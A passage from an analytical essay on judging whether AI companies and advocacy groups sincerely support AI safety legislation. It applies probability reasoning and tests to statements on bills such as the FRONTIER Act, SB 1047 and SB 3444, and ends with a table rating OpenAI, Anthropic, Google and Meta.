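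The calculation also leaves out companies that want a law, but a milder one than any on offer. Suppose such a company has a 0.8 probability of opposing all five bills and a 0.6 probability of staying opposed after the repairs, because the repaired bill is still too strict for it. If the observer starts by treating the three explanations as equally likely, the same two observations put the probability of the tactic at 52 percent, the wish for a milder law at 45 percent and full sincerity at 3 percent. The observer can then be fairly sure that the company's stated objections were not its real ones, but can't tell whether it would accept any law.

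Estimated probabilities are most useful for locating a disagreement. Two aides who reach different verdicts on a company may find that they agree about everything except whether an amendment fixed the fault, which they can check by reading the bill. They should write down their estimates before the company's next statement, because afterward they could easily believe they had expected it all along.

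### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying ratios works only if each observation adds new information. Suppose a company belongs to two associations. Each writes a letter opposing a bill, and both sign a third letter together. If each letter has a ratio of 2 and the observer multiplies all three, the odds reach 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent. But if one committee of lobbyists agreed on the position and the associations then sent it three times, the letters together have a ratio of only 2, and the probability is 67 percent. Even a ratio of 2 assumes the company had some part in the decision.

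Counting the names on a list of supporters can also lead someone to overestimate how many independent organizations want a bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* has 25 names, including supporters of the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. Meta is on the list, and so is ITI, which counted Meta as a member in 2022. Andreessen Horowitz is on it too, along with the American Innovators Network, a group it backs.

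Anthropic's departure from ITI in September 2026 shows how far a member and its association can disagree. According to Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026), ITI said that Anthropic left because of the members' "broad consensus position" against advancing three bills on AI chips, one of which would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling. Anyone who attributed ITI's positions to all its members would have recorded Anthropic as opposing the bills that led it to leave. Google and OpenAI are also members, but ITI's claim of a consensus is only weak evidence of what either thinks.

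A joint letter that almost everyone signs is also weak evidence about any one signer. Axios reported that Anthropic was the only major company that did not directly sign a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download. The companies that signed have very different views on safety law, so their signatures hardly help to tell them apart.

### Condemning a sincere objector

Groups that campaign for AI regulation also oppose AI bills. In June 2026 several of them objected to the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that would have set federal safety duties and overridden state laws on AI development. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but "net-negative as written."

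A trade association can sound much the same. In *APRA’s Data Restriction Changes Fail to Protect American Innovation, US Competitiveness*, SIIA agreed that Congress was right to act on privacy but warned that the bill's limits on data use would hold back American AI. The form of the statement doesn't distinguish the two speakers, so an observer has to look at what each committed to.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) committed himself to a specific objection to the draft federal bill and a specific fix. He argued that courts would judge state laws by their effect on AI development, even if the laws did not mention it, citing a Supreme Court case that struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses. On that reading, the draft could override state laws on children's chatbots and block stronger safety laws that states might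 otherwise pass by 2029. He proposed overriding state laws only on subjects where the federal law set its own rules. If the sponsors made that clear, he predicted, an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the bill or become neutral.

Bullock had made this objection before the draft was written, arguing in *AI Federalism* (2025) that Congress could not divide authority over AI between the states and the federal government "in a single stroke."

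The sponsors then narrowed the clause. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the July bill "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies," which is close to what Bullock had asked for. He called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction," though he still saw flaws. He had also wanted stronger whistleblower protections, and the new bill had none, so he evidently cared less about those than about preemption.

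Bullock therefore passes the amendment test. He also passes the same-content test, because he had argued that serious AI regulation would need federal expertise and then praised a federal bill that would build it. The consumer group Public Knowledge changed its position in the same way. It had opposed the June draft over preemption while offering to work with the sponsors, and it then backed the narrower bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from Lori Trahan's office.

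The sponsors had an interest in publicizing critics they had won over, so their press releases can't show how critics reacted overall. In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Lori Trahan's office, Nathan Calvin of Encode called the July bill "meaningfully better" but said important issues remained. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, who had supported the June draft, credited researchers and civil society advocates with improving it. In this case at least, objections that proposed a specific fix helped the sponsors write the bill.

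Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, is harder to judge. It had paid for ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, Roll Call (2026) reported. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it credited the sponsors with fixing some problems and raised several more:

| ARI's objection in July | Was the fault in the June draft? |
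|---|---|
| Preemption has no end date | No, it would have lasted three years |
| Whistleblowers have no way to report violations | No, the draft had limited protections |
| State laws stop applying years before federal auditors are ready | Probably, since it also relied on auditors whom the government had yet to license |
| Developers decide whether to release a dangerous model | Apparently, since it set duties to publish, report and undergo audits |

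The revision created the faults in the first two rows, so ARI could not have raised them earlier. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill, also wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. An observer should look more closely at the last objection and check whether ARI made it in June.

ARI has made its future conduct easier to test by listing, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, minimum conditions that any federal framework must meet. If a bill met all of them and ARI still opposed it for a previously unstated reason, ARI would fail the test just as a company would.

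Privacy groups had a similar dispute over preemption. EPIC supported ADPPA and APRA despite their preemption clauses but opposed the weaker SECURE Data Act. Its position followed the strength of the rules, as one would expect if its stated position was sincere. None of the three bills offered the federal floor that Californians for Consumer Privacy had asked for, so there is not enough evidence to say whether that group would have supported a bill that did.

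Unlike companies, advocacy groups bear none of the costs of strict rules. A group's support for the strictest bill is therefore weak evidence of its sincerity, just as a company's support for the mildest bill is. Accepting a compromise that some allies dislike is stronger evidence, as when EPIC and Public Knowledge accepted some preemption.

### Clearing a tactical one

An observer can also give a company too much credit. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors and one on companion chatbots for children. All four had already passed the legislature, as Lehane acknowledged in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

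Late support for a bill still has some value, because a governor can veto it, as Newsom did with SB 1047. OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom* (2026), dated 28 August, says the company "strongly supports" the chatbot bill, so OpenAI gave up the chance to ask quietly for a veto. But the company didn't risk having its support carry the bills through a close vote.

Suppose, for illustration, that once a bill has passed, a sincere company would endorse it with a probability of 0.8 and a tactical company with a probability of 0.6. The ratio is 0.75, so an endorsement lowers a 73 percent suspicion that the company is tactical only to 67 percent. While the bill could still easily fail, the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.1, and an endorsement would lower that suspicion from 73 to 35 percent.

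Support for a weak bill can mislead too, particularly if the bill has a good name. The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in April 2026, SB 3444, is called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act. Its definition of critical harm, as reported in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), has almost the same thresholds as the RAISE Act, which New York legislators passed in 2025. But the RAISE Act used them to bar the release of dangerous models, while SB 3444 would limit when people could sue over the harm, though it would protect only developers that had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. An observer who counted endorsements of "AI safety bills" would give a company equal credit for supporting either one.

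A company also risks little by endorsing a bill that is unlikely to pass. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, and that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

Some statements sound like endorsements but take no position on a bill. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) called many provisions of the Obernolte–Trahan draft "thoughtful and worthy of support" without naming them. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, TechNet welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation." Neither statement supported the bill or named a fault the sponsors could fix, so neither gave a position that could be tested later. The log should record the praise and list the position as "none found."

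### Treating a company as unchanging or of one mind

OpenAI's record on state laws looks contradictory if one ignores the dates. In March 2025, Chris Lehane argued for a federal arrangement in which companies "don't have to go through the state stuff," Insurance Journal (2025) reported. In July 2026, he praised the laws of California, New York and Illinois but warned that further additions could lead to "policy creep." Eight weeks later, he wrote that until Congress acted, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar."

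Lehane said that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four California bills and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. That is a legitimate reason, and the company's models had improved quickly. But OpenAI also had political reasons to move, since a Senate draft that included a power to block releases was under negotiation that month. If capabilities rather than politics changed OpenAI's mind, we should expect it to keep supporting strict rules even when the threat of stricter ones fades.

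An observer should therefore judge a company separately for each period, and give old evidence less weight when the company has explained a change and acted on it. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 in 2024 is good evidence about what it wanted then, but weaker evidence about what it wanted in 2026, after it had recommended Illinois's audits for the whole country.

A company's own statements can also obscure when it supported a bill and which provisions it supported. In September, Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported." But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) recorded no public stance on that bill as late as November 2025, after Newsom had signed it. Lehane also said that OpenAI supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. It did support the yearly compliance audits, but it opposed the risk evaluations.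 Each endorsement therefore needs a date and a provision number.

People inside a company may also disagree. Greg Brockman gave money to a super PAC that campaigned against the RAISE Act's sponsor, and OpenAI later praised the act. Dario Amodei said he had not read the bill that his own staff gave to Congress. In both cases an observer could mistake one person's or team's choice for a company-wide plan, so the log should note whether the company later corrected that choice.

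### Four companies

| | Same-content test | "Too early" test | Amendment test | Its own proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Unfinished: named federal duties in 2026, but no endorsement of a federal bill containing them found | Poor in 2022, when it named no condition for stricter rules; better in 2023 | Not enough evidence: no amendment could meet its objection to SB 1047 | Audits and incident reports, but no power to block a release |
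| **Anthropic** | Backed state laws while preferring a federal one | Mostly passed: said in 2024 that stricter rules might suit in two or three years, and backed some in 2026 | Passed on SB 1047 and SB 53 | Strong framework in June 2026, weaker draft bill by October |
| **Google** | Not enough evidence | Not enough evidence | Not enough evidence: "oppose unless amended" on SB 1047, no later position found | Listed terms for a federal privacy law; no AI bill found |
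| **Meta** | Weak pass on political ads in 2018; not enough evidence on privacy or AI | Not enough evidence | Not enough evidence: "concerns" about SB 1047, no later position found | Asked for a law like the GDPR in 2019; no AI bill found |

Anthropic never told states to wait for Congress, so its first entry is not a plain pass. In June 2026 it urged the federal government not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards, according to The Star's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

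OpenAI's first entry could change soon. Lehane wrote in September that the company expected to support federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar." A reintroduced FRONTIER Act would give OpenAI a chance to support such a bill while its outcome was still uncertain.

A finding of "not enough evidence" doesn't clear a company. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed proposals and letters, which give critics more to find fault with. An observer who counted only the faults would rate Google and Meta above both because they have said less in public. Meta's support for the SANDBOX Act doesn't show whether it would accept a safety law, because a company could want exemptions from some federal rules either way.
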